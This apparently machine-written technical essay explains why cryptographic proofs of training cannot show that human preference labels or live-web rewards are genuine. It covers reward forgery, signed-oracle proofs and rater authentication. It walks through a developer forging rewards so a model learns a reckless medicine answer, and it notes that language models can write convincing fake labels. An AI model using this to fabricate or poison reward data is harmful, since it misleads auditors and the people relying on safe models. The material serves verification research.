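# Human ratings and live environments as reward inputs that cryptographic proofs of training cannot cover

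## Background: where rewards come from and what a proof of training says

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts text well. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and the optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewards come from sources including paid human raters, test programs, simulated software and live websites.

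Since 2023, cryptographers have worked on a way for outsiders to check how a model was trained. A proof of training lets the organisation that trained a model (the developer) show that its weights came from running a stated procedure on a fixed set of data, without revealing the data or the weights. The auditor is whoever checks the developer's claim, whether a regulator, a hired firm or a member of the public. Rewards enter the training computation as data, so whether the auditor can learn anything about them from a proof depends on exactly what the proof establishes.

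### How a reward changes a model

To train a model to solve equations, a developer gives it a prompt $x$, and the model generates a response $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, randomly sampling each token from the probabilities its weights produce. The record of this attempt is called a rollout. If the task also involves acting, the rollout includes the model's tool calls, such as search queries or terminal commands, and their results. Some process assigns the rollout a reward $r(x, y)$, and an optimiser then makes the tokens in highly rewarded rollouts more probable.

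In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) summarises, the model produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the procedure turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, those with a negative one less, and a penalty term keeps the model close to a reference copy. Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The successful one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If somebody changes one of the zeros to a one, the two ones now get 1 each and the remaining zeros −1. A single false reward therefore alters the push on all four rollouts, including the three whose records are accurate.

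When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out such groups, as *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains. Honest developers therefore already discard some rollouts because of their rewards, so an auditor cannot conclude from missing rollouts alone that a developer hid something.

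### Four sources of reward

Human judgement made reinforcement learning practical for chat assistants. A rater compares two responses to the same prompt and records which is better; this record is called a preference label. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters commonly use a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", though training often keeps only which response won. The winner only has to be better than the other response, so both may be wrong. For the most popular models, specialised vendors organise professional raters and deliver the labels in weekly batches. Lambert gives a six-week contract of about 500,000 dollars as a smaller example, and reports that some vendors delivered what they had contracted for only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model comes with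 both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

People cannot rate millions of rollouts, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to imitate the raters. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The usual link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry formula,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

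in which $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum of $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all labels. If the reward model currently scores the chosen response 0.5 and the rejected one 1.5, that label contributes a loss of 1.31, and the next correction pushes the first score up and the second down. Only differences count; adding ten to every score changes nothing. The finished reward model then scores new rollouts that no rater has ever seen.

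For mathematics and programming, a developer can often do without human raters. A short program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs the generated code against a test suite, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term *DéjàQ* (2026) also uses. "Verifiable" here means that a program can check the answer, not that an outsider can verify which reward the developer recorded.

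In many tasks, the model acts on an environment during training. An environment is software or an outside service that returns observations and often a reward. The developer owns some environments, such as a code repository on an isolated machine, an imitation web shop, or a simulated customer whose lines another model writes. The developer runs this software and keeps the logs, so it could in principle rerun an episode and compare the result with the logs.

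Interactions with live websites and outside services cannot be rerun in this way. A model in training may query a real search engine or call a commercial data service, and its reward may depend on the reply. An hour later, the same request may return a different reply, and the developer may have the only copy of the original.

One rollout can draw on several of these sources. A model being trained as a research assistant might search the live web, run code on the developer's machine and get its final score from a reward model trained on human labels. A reward record is the stored data behind a reward, whether that is a preference label, a web response or an environment log.

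### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A Merkle tree extends this to large collections. Its builder hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. To show that a record belongs to the collection, its owner supplies the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root, about twenty for a million records.

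A commitment is a short value published early to fix a set of data. It must be binding, meaning its publisher cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data before it is opened. A Merkle root over records mixed with random values can serve as a commitment. The holder of a secret key can compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but it does not show that the message is true.

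Proof systems work on equations, so someone must first rewrite the computation as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Matrix products fit this format well, but exponentials and rounding do not, so systems for language models usually handle those with lookup tables. The prover's secret inputs to the circuit, such as the training data and intermediate values, are called the private witness. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means the auditor learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

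### The statement that a proof establishes

Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the notion its formal definition in 2023. Leaving notation aside, an accepted proof establishes the following: there exist data $D$ and randomness $s$ such that

$$D \text{ opens the commitment } c \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Train}(\theta_0, D, s) = \theta_T.$$

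Here $\theta_0$ is the initial weights and $\theta_T$ is the final weights, which the developer has also committed to. $\mathrm{Train}$ is the whole stated procedure, including the architecture, number of steps, learning rate and batch size. The randomness $s$ determines details such as the order of the data. In the definition by Garg and colleagues, the developer commits to both $s$ and $D$.

The developer chooses $D$, and the words "there exist" put no condition on how the data were produced. Garg and colleagues explicitly assume that the trainer generates the commitment to data and randomness honestly. They suggest that if the data come from another model, that model could sign its outputs and the proof could check the signatures. They leave this step out of their protocol because it adds little overhead compared with the proof of training itself.

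The randomness raises a smaller version of the same problem. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a prover who picks the random seed can bias the model even when every training step is correct. Garg and colleagues mention an easy remedy, which is to let the verifier generate the seed. This remedy doesn't work for reward records, because the verifier cannot generate human raters' judgments of a model's answers.

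In reinforcement learning, $D$ has to include the prompts and the reward records, and also the rollouts unless the proof regenerates them from the seed. A developer can move part of this material from the data into the computation. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves that a given score came from a committed reward model. For reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, it took between 49.8 and 206.1 seconds per score. At the lower figure, proving the scores for a million rollouts would take about nineteen months on the same machine. The proof does not cover the conversion of raw text into numbers, and Liao and colleagues state that they do not claim to prove that the reward model is well trained or unbiased. A developer could also prove that the reward model was trained on committed labels, which would link the final weights to the scores and the scores to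 the labels. The labels themselves would still be data that the developer supplied.

### How far the proofs have come

The 2023 protocol handles logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. Training on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each takes roughly one second, but the prover needed 518 seconds for the main phase and about an hour for checks on the data.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs of training for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, with each training iteration taking 15 minutes to prove. An auditor can check the proof in 130 milliseconds regardless of the number of iterations, but proving time grows with each iteration, so ten thousand would take 104 days. For language models with up to 13 billion parameters, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025)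 reports proofs for steps of a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider full proofs of training impractical at the scale of language models, so their system *zkLLMPoT*, the most recent with "proof of training" in its name, certifies a property of the finished weights instead. The auditor fixes an objective, such as the model's average error in predicting text, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor picks the test sequences only after that commitment, and the developer then proves what value the committed weights attain on them. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on the length of the training run. Reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, but these are sums of separate measurements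 on synthetic inputs, not timings of one complete proof. Since the proof does not cover the training data, a model trained on invented preference labels would pass as easily as any other with the same test results.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes an architecture designed to verify the training runs of the largest models. The developer commits to a training specification, a dataset and the initial weights. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results, while devices under the auditor's control, or network cards with attested firmware, hash the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks training steps and individual numbers at random, and the developer proves that they are correct. With 4,605 sampled entries, a deviation that affects at least 1% of the entries escapes detection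 with a probability of about $10^{-20}$.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that all this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the pass that computes the weight updates) in the floating-point arithmetic that graphics processors use, even for a transformer with a million parameters, and that failing to produce one would force a redesign.

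The architecture covers dense pretraining, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Reinforcement learning is one of its thirteen open problems. In the sketched solution, the developer would commit to the random seeds, so that it can reproduce each rollout exactly, and any reward model would have its own training commitment. The recommended starting point is rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, where the reward is a fixed function of the answer. The sketch does not cover a person's choice between two responses or a reply from a website.

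### The developer as adversary

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues watch the network traffic because, they write, a developer that supplies all the commitments can fabricate a mutually consistent set for computations that never took place. A device on the network cable makes it harder to fabricate the training computation, but it does little to stop fabricated rewards, because an invented preference label is sent as the same kind of bytes as a real one.

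The relevant adversary is therefore a developer that controls its own records and wants an auditor to accept a false claim about its rewards. It holds the database of labels, operates the environments, stores the web responses, and decides what to commit to and when. It does not need to cheat in the training run, because a correct run on false records yields a valid proof. The malicious trainer in Liang and colleagues instead swaps weights, changes the objective or adapts the model to the test, and soundness stops those attacks.

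Such a developer can engage in fabrication, which means creating reward records for events that did not happen as recorded. Human labels are costly and slow to collect, which gives developers a reason to fabricate them. Many teams use feedback from AI models instead for the same reason, according to Lambert, and outsiders do not know the balance between the two in the latest models. A developer that had promised a regulator human-rated safety data could have a model write the labels and file them under the names of raters. It could also invent the log of an episode that it never ran. The developer can instead engage in selection, which means using only some of its genuine records, chosen for their content, without disclosing the choice. Every remaining label is authentic, but the set may still support a conclusion that the full set would contradict.

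The developer cannot break the cryptography, so it cannot find two datasets with the same hash or forge a signature under a key it does not hold. But it may hold more keys than the auditor supposes, and it can pay or pressure a vendor to sign what it wants. The auditor also cannot demand to see everything, because even an honest developer has good reasons to keep its raters' identities, its users' conversations and its training methods confidential.

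## Why a proof stops at the rater and the live environment

### A forgery that the proof accepts

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a model in training produces four answers: a cautious one, a reckless one and two vague ones. A rater marks the cautious answer best, so the developer's database holds the rewards $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. GRPO turns these into advantages of about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Before publishing any commitment, the developer changes the rewards to $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, so the advantage of 1.73 goes to the reckless answer.

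In a toy calculation of the effect, the model can give only these four answers, each with probability 25%. Every answer starts with a score of zero, probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and one training step adds a quarter of each answer's advantage to its score. With the genuine rewards, that step raises the cautious answer to 37% and lowers the other three to 21% each, whereas with the forged rewards it raises the reckless answer to 37% and lowers the cautious one to 21%.

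Rounding aside, a circuit for this step has to check, among other things, that

$$R_i(R_i-1)=0,\qquad 4\mu=\sum_i R_i,\qquad 4\sigma^2=\sum_i (R_i-\mu)^2,\qquad \hat A_i\,\sigma = R_i-\mu.$$

The four equations require that every reward is 0 or 1, that the mean and standard deviation are right, and that the advantages follow from them. Both versions satisfy all four, with $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1875$. Also checking the average reward or the share of successes would not expose the forgery, because it only changes which answer holds the 1.

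The developer then commits to the forged data $D'$ with a commitment $c'$, trains on them and gets weights $\theta'_T$. The proof of training establishes that some data open $c'$ and lead to $\theta'_T$ under the stated procedure. This is true because $D'$ does both, and soundness only guards against false statements. Many proof systems also have a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that an extraction procedure could recover the secret inputs from any prover that convinces the auditor. Here it would recover $D'$, which the developer does hold.

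The proof cannot include a condition that $D'$ be genuine, because that depends on what the rater did, and no equation over the record's contents can express it. If the rater had in fact preferred the reckless answer, an honest developer would hold the same bytes. Dropping the secrecy and giving the auditor all of $D'$ would not help either, because the auditor would have nothing to compare $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ with.

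### Authentic data as an assumption

Research on proofs of training generally assumes that this problem does not arise, and *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption explicitly. The paper proposes a measure of how well a model will perform on new data, computed by repeatedly shifting the trained weights slightly and recording how much the training loss changes. A developer can prove the result in zero knowledge. For an image classifier trained for 150 passes through its data, the proof takes 88.87 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours to prove every training step.

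Tan and colleagues' threat model allows the developer to deviate from the training procedure, but not to craft, replace or modify the committed dataset. They describe this assumption as consistent with the existing proof-of-training literature, citing four works. They leave authentication of the dataset to external mechanisms, trusted data sources or additional proofs.

The assumption is easy to check when the dataset is a public image collection, because the auditor can hash the published files and compare the result with the commitment. The auditor can't do this for a developer's preference labels, which have no published original. The sharpness measure can't be expected to expose bad labels either. It flags some damaged models, including ones with backdoors, but labels that consistently favour reckless answers are presumably as easy to learn as labels that favour cautious ones.

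Putting a reward model between the raters and the training run only moves the opportunity for forgery to the ratings used to train the reward model. VRMaaS, Liao and colleagues' system for proving reward-model scores, defends against a provider that uses a cheaper model, changes the numerical settings or attaches a score to the wrong request. Each accepted score carries an identifier computed from fields including the requester, hashes of the prompt and the response, and a one-time number. The prototype rejected every tested substitution of such fields, whereas an ordinary proof of the model's computation, wrapped for checking on a blockchain, stayed valid after six kinds of substitution. These checks would make it much harder for a developer to pass off the cautious answer's score as the reckless answer's.

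Their threat model excludes the quality of the reward model, and they guarantee only that the score follows from the prescribed computation. A developer can therefore forge the labels from which the reward model learns. Suppose the reward model scores the cautious answer 0.5 and the reckless one 1.5, as in the earlier example. A genuine label in favour of the cautious answer produces a loss of 1.31 and an update that narrows the gap. Reversing the label lowers the loss to 0.31 and makes the update widen the gap instead. After enough reversed labels, the reward model scores reckless answers highly, and the developer can produce a valid proof for each score.

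### Putting the rater into the statement

Theorists can write the rater into the statement itself by treating the rater as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can query but not compute. An oracle-aided computation is an ordinary program $C$ that can also send a question $q$ to a function $f$ and receive $f(q)$. The program cannot look inside $f$. The prover, here the developer, claims that there is a secret input $w$ for which

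$$C^f(x, w) = 1,$$

where $x$ is the public part of the claim. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of an AI system that declares an employee fit to work at heights. The medical records are $w$, the conclusion is $x$, and a physician who answers questions about the records is $f$.

For reward data, $w$ would contain the rollouts and labels, and $x$ would contain the commitment and the final claim. The program $C$ would send every recorded comparison to the rater, check the replies against the labels, and then check the training. The forged record of the medicine question would fail because $f$ would return the cautious answer.

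In this model, $f$ is a fixed function that the auditor can also query. An auditor who had all of $w$ could rerun $C$ and repeat every query, but the developer wants to keep $w$ confidential. Chiesa and colleagues therefore ask whether every oracle-aided computation has a zero-knowledge proof, even if the auditor may take as long as the computation, or polynomially longer.

They prove that the answer is no in the random oracle model, where $f$ is chosen uniformly at random from all functions and then fixed. For one particular computation, no protocol can be complete, sound and witness hiding. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the auditor of a true claim. Soundness is required only against provers with limited computing time. Witness hiding means that the auditor may learn something about $w$ but cannot recover it in full or find other data that would pass. Witness hiding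 is weaker than zero knowledge, so the result also rules out zero knowledge.

### The table with a hidden row

The proof uses a table of random bits with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns. Each row has an $m$-bit label $w$, and the entry in column $i$ is the first bit of $f(w \| i)$, the oracle's answer to the label followed by the column number. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, and the secret input is that row's label.

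Anyone who knows the label can check the claim with $m$ queries. Without it, the best method is to try rows, each of which is all zeros with probability $2^{-m}$. For $m = 100$, someone who tries a billion rows succeeds with probability below $10^{-20}$. An auditor has to write out a row's label to query one of its entries, so they cannot query the hidden row without already knowing which one it is.

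Now suppose that the real table has no all-zero row, which happens about 37% of the time when $m$ is large. The claim is false, and a cheating prover tries to pass it off as true. It picks a row at random and runs the honest prover's program with that row's label as the secret input. When the program queries the chosen row, the cheating prover sets the bits to zero before passing them on. It passes on all other answers unchanged. For $m = 3$ and the chosen row 101, the two tables might look like this:

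| Row label | Real table, which the auditor queries | Altered table, which the honest prover's program sees |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |

In a world where the altered table is the real one, the claim is true, so by completeness the auditor must accept after an honest interaction. In the actual world the claim is false, so by soundness the auditor must reject. An auditor who never reads row 101 gets the same oracle answers and messages in both worlds, and so makes the same decision. To decide correctly, the auditor must read that hidden row, which requires having learned its label from the prover. An onlooker who tests every row in the auditor's queries will therefore find the secret.

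Completeness only covers tables drawn at random, so the altered table must also look like a random one. It does, because every table with exactly one all-zero row can arise from $2^m - 1$ tables with none, one for each nonzero pattern the row could have held. Overwriting a random row with zeros therefore produces all such tables equally often.

Write $\alpha$ for the probability that the auditor wrongly rejects an honest prover, $\beta$ for the probability that a cheating prover succeeds, and $\varepsilon$ for the probability that someone with the auditor's view recovers a valid secret. Chiesa and colleagues show that

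$$\alpha + \beta + \varepsilon \;\ge\; \left(1 - 2^{-m}\right)^{2^m} \approx 0.37.$$

A protocol that fails at most 1% of the time on each of the first two counts reveals the secret with a probability of at least 35%.

An auditor could bring in a rival company to dispute the developer's claims, much as in debate, an AI safety proposal in which two provers argue before a weaker judge. If both companies know the secret, either can leak it. If only the developer knows it, the auditor and an efficient rival are equivalent to a single auditor doing more work, so the same bound applies.

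### What a signature changes

The impossibility rests on the auditor having no way to check an oracle answer other than asking the question again. A signed oracle removes this obstacle. It returns

$$\hat f(q) = (a, \sigma), \qquad a = f(q), \quad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, (q, a)),$$

where $sk$ is a secret signing key, and anyone with the matching public key $vk$ can check $\sigma$ without contacting the oracle.

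The developer proves in zero knowledge that it holds a secret input $w$ and a list of signed answers such that $C$ accepts when run on them and every signature is valid under $vk$. Handing the auditor every question, answer and signature would also be sound, but it would reveal the data. Checking the developer's statement requires no oracle, so ordinary proof systems can prove it. Chiesa and colleagues construct zero-knowledge proofs of this kind for every oracle-aided computation, assuming only collision-resistant hash functions that stay secure against someone with access to the signed oracle. The auditor's work grows only slightly with the length of the computation, and the auditor contacts the oracle once, to get the public key.

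Soundness follows from the difficulty of forging signatures. If a false claim convinces the auditor, the extraction procedure recovers a list of signed answers on which $C$ accepts. At least one of these answers differs from what the oracle would have said, since otherwise the claim would be true. That answer carries a valid signature that the oracle never issued. In the medicine example, the developer would have to forge the rater's signature on a choice of the reckless answer, because the rater signed a choice of the cautious one.

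The basic protocol is a feasibility result. A cheating prover can pass one session with a probability of up to about three quarters, so the parties repeat it. With a standard security parameter of 128, they run 128 sessions in 257 rounds, which lowers the probability to about $10^{-16}$. According to Chiesa and colleagues, modern hash-based proofs could replace the basic protocol and make the construction practical.

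The security of the scheme now depends on the signer. Chiesa and colleagues have a human oracle sign their own judgements. For an experiment, the laboratory signs, and for a database or a model, trusted hardware could sign. The signer must sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. If it fails to do either, false claims can get through. The signer also sees every question, and the questions contain the confidential data, so it must keep them private. Leaking them would expose the developer's secrets but would not make a false claim provable.

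In the construction, both parties also request the public key from the signed oracle. If the auditor took the key from the developer instead, the developer could generate its own key pair and sign whatever it liked. The proof covers only the signed answers that the computation uses, so a developer could ask for a million judgements and build $w$ from the half it prefers, and every signature in the proof would still be valid.

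### Earlier results on oracle queries

Signed oracle answers go back to Chiesa and Tromer, in *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (2010). They wanted to let parties who distrust one another pass on data with a proof that its entire history followed certain rules. Such a proof must show that earlier proofs are valid, and if checking those involves oracle queries, the new proof must cover the queries too. They solved this problem with a signature card, a simple device that signs its answers. Their proofs were already quick to check, and the 2026 construction adds zero knowledge and extends the approach beyond random oracles.

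*On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) studies proofs that a verifier checks by reading a few randomly chosen places. It shows that, without signatures, such proofs cannot in general save the verifier substantial work on computations that query a random oracle.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, extended this to proofs that are sound only against provers with limited computing power, and to interactive ones. This stronger result matters because the practical systems, and the positive results for signed oracles, rely on that weaker kind of soundness. The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2024 and in conference proceedings in December 2025.

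Suppose a computation's result depends on each of a million oracle answers. If a prover changes one answer, an auditor who repeats a thousand of the questions has a 99.9% chance of missing the change. Barbara and colleagues show that, for computations in general, the number of queries the auditor makes must grow in proportion to the length of the computation. They also show that, for claims about a secret input, the prover's messages cannot be much shorter than the computation, even if the auditor can make many more queries. The table with the hidden row comes from their paper.

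### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed how to overcome the limit on efficient verification for computations whose result does not depend on every oracle answer. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. If no more than that fraction of the recorded answers is false, the output is still correct. If more are false, the auditor will probably find one by asking the oracle a random sample of the questions again. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the probability that 500 such checks find no false answer is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. In one of their protocols, the number of oracle queries is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of rounds is constant, however long the computation.

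In reinforcement learning, later questions depend on earlier answers, because earlier rewards shape the model whose responses a rater compares later. A dishonest prover could exploit this by switching between several slightly different histories during the protocol. Chen and colleagues' protocol against provers with unlimited computing power requires the prover to send checksums of all the answers at the start. The number of queries then also grows with the number of levels, which is the number of times a new batch of questions depends on earlier answers. If the model's weights change after every batch of rewards, each training step adds a level.

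Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that would change if a few of their answers were different means little. A developer could add redundancy by asking the same question in different words or taking the majority answer of several people.

Whether a training run is robust depends on what the developer claims about it. A claim that exactly these labels produced exactly these weights is not robust, because changing a single reward changes the weights. A broad claim, such as that human feedback made the model more helpful on average, may well be robust. But a robust claim has to hold for the worst possible choice of changed answers. With a million labels, a tolerance of 1% allows 10,000 false ones, and a developer could put them all on questions about medicines. For a claim about behaviour in a narrow area, somebody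 would first have to show that it remains true even if all the false labels are in that area.

Their protocol for robust computations also shows the auditor some of the questions. Chiesa and colleagues point out that showing them can defeat the purpose when the data are confidential, since a question about whether a given molecule binds to its target reveals the molecule.

Chen and colleagues have another protocol for oracles whose answers are values of a low-degree polynomial. The auditor needs only one query, and the computation does not have to be robust. They mention the web as a possible application, because any database can be extended to such a polynomial. But the value of that polynomial at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database. For a live website, somebody would have to hold a complete and unchanging copy and answer the query honestly, and the auditor cannot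 assume that anyone would.

### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility theorem shows that some oracle-aided computation has no private proof, but this does not by itself rule out a proof that covers human ratings. The theorem's example is extreme because a single query contains the whole secret, while a question to a rater contains only one prompt and its responses. An auditor who resubmits 1,000 of a million comparisons to raters sees 0.1% of the data, which a developer may find acceptable.

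The random oracle is also a poor model of a person, because its answers are independent coin tosses, while human preferences follow patterns. Reward models work because of these patterns. A proof system might be able to exploit them too, and Chen and colleagues present their polynomial protocol as a step towards oracles that a simple model can learn. But a forger can also exploit them, by using a reward model to write plausible labels.

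In another respect, the theorem makes the auditor's task easier than it is in practice, because its oracle always gives everyone the same answer. A rater who is asked the same question again makes a new judgement, and a different answer may only mean that the rater is inconsistent. A live website may also have changed since the model visited it.

If the auditor has no source of evidence except the developer, a much simpler argument applies. Imagine an honest developer whose rater chose the reckless answer, and a dishonest one whose rater chose the cautious answer and who forged the record. Both can send the auditor identical messages. If the auditor accepts the honest developer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forger succeeds with the same probability, so

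$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1.$$

An auditor who checks the proof can tell real ratings or site replies from fabricated ones no better than by tossing a coin. This holds for every protocol, private or not, and doesn't depend on a random oracle. The only remedy is evidence controlled by someone other than the developer, such as a signature the rater makes when giving the judgement or a web proof of a site's reply.

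Neither argument applies to rewards from a deterministic program. If the reward is 1 when the model's answer equals a committed solution and 0 otherwise, the circuit can compute the reward itself instead of reading it from a record. Giving a wrong answer a reward of 1 then violates an equation, and the proof fails. The same applies in principle to a test suite or a simulated shop if its code and all its inputs are fixed, though for large programs it may take less computation for the auditor to replay the episode than for the developer to prove it. If the program takes input from a clock, a network or a person, that input is again a record that the developer supplied.

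## Establishing that human preference labels are genuine

In the signed-oracle construction of Chiesa and colleagues, each signature covers both the question and the answer. When the oracle is a rater, the question has to include everything the rater saw, because the developer can later change anything the signature doesn't cover.

### What the rater signs

Suppose the rater in the medicine example uses a phone app. The app shows the four answers in random order, and the rater taps the cautious one, which appears third. The app then assembles a record and signs it with the rater's secret key.

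| Field | Example entry | Later alteration that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Is it safe to take these two medicines together?" | Moving the label to another question |
| Responses in the order shown | Full texts: 1 vague, 2 reckless, 3 cautious, 4 vague | Rewording an answer, or rearranging them so that the reckless one is third |
| Instructions | Hash of the guidelines, version 7, and of the screen layout | Showing the auditor different guidelines |
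| Choice | 3 | Declaring another answer the winner |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:32:10 UTC | Redating the label to fit another model or project |
| Session number | Session 48, item 17 | Passing off a copy as a second judgement |
| Rater key | Fingerprint of the rater's public key | Crediting the label to someone else, such as a pharmacist |

One signature has to cover all seven fields. If the app signed each field separately, the developer could pair the choice from one record with the responses from another, and every signature would still be valid.

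The signed time comes from the phone's clock. Nobody can change it after signing, but the rater or the app may have set it wrongly, so the auditor needs an early commitment or an outside timestamp to confirm it. Gaps and repeats in the session numbers can indicate omitted or repeated labels, but only if the developer committed to the records early.

A rater's key signs the data in the record, which may differ from what the rater saw on the screen. If the developer writes the app, it can show the cautious answer third but list the reckless one third in the record. When the rater picks the third answer, the key signs a choice the rater never made. To prevent this, someone other than the developer could supply the app and let the auditor inspect its code. Attested hardware, a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran, could show that the phone used the inspected version.

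### Who holds the signing key

If the key sits in a security chip on the rater's device, the developer cannot sign for a real rater without that device. The developer can still create keys on its own devices and register them under invented names, or pay a rater to hand over an unlocked phone. The project also needs a way to replace keys when raters lose their phones. The developer could falsely report a phone lost and register its own key in a real person's name.

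The rating company could instead hold one key and sign every label that its raters deliver. The developer then needs the company's help to fabricate labels, but the company can fabricate them without any rater knowing. It has a motive even if the developer never asks, because invented labels cost less than real ones. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes data companies that advertised customers they had never worked with, which is a reason not to rely on a company's signature alone. The company's contracts, payroll and tax records could support the signature, because inventing a consistent set of these for hundreds of people takes effort.

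If the developer holds the signing key, it can sign any record it likes. Its signature can only show that nobody outside the developer altered the data, so it is no evidence that the developer itself was honest.

An auditor could require two signatures on each label, one from the rater's device and one from the labeling company. Labels would then be harder to fabricate because the developer would need both signatures, but collusion would still be possible. Someone independent of the developer also has to keep the list of registered keys, since a developer that controls the list can add as many fake raters as it wants.

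### Invented raters and multiple accounts

A developer can register 200 keys of its own and have a language model make all the choices. Each record would be valid, because a signature shows only that it was made with a registered key, not that a person made the choice.

An auditor may not be able to detect fabricated labels from the labels alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation (2026)* compared models with people on text-classification tasks drawn from 14 papers. Agreement between models and human annotators closely followed agreement among the humans, falling on the harder tasks. The 165 crowd workers recruited for the study agreed with the human annotators less than the models did. Classifying texts differs from choosing between chatbot answers, but these results suggest that an auditor who treats low agreement as a sign of fabrication might reject real crowd workers'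 labels and accept fabricated ones.

Standard quality checks have the same weakness. Phelim Bradley, chief executive of the recruitment platform Prolific, writes in an open letter that his research team sent AI agents through a survey, and the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every quality measure. The team also studied real respondents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,200 people on ten platforms. An automated check of the respondent's computing environment flagged 11 to 16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and at most 1% on every other platform. Most of the flagged responses looked like old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific has a commercial interest in these figures, which describe outsiders trying to earn money. They don't measure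 how often a developer or a rating company invents its own workforce. Bank payments and contact with the raters would be better evidence of whether the raters are real.

One real person can also work under many names. Shared internet addresses, devices and bank accounts expose careless cases, but an organised group can use a separate phone and account for each identity. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Pinzón, who was not involved in the Prolific study, describes a problem that is broader than chatbots and includes coordinated human fraud.

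A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to limit each person to one account. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has no credential yet. It then signs a secret number $s$ that the applicant has chosen, using a method that keeps the number hidden from the issuer. To join a labelling project, the holder computes a pseudonym

$$p = H(s, \text{project name}),$$

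where $H$ is a hash function, and proves in zero knowledge that the issuer signed the $s$ inside it. Joining the same project twice gives the same $p$, so the second account is refused. Another project's name gives a different $p$, and nobody without $s$ can link the two.

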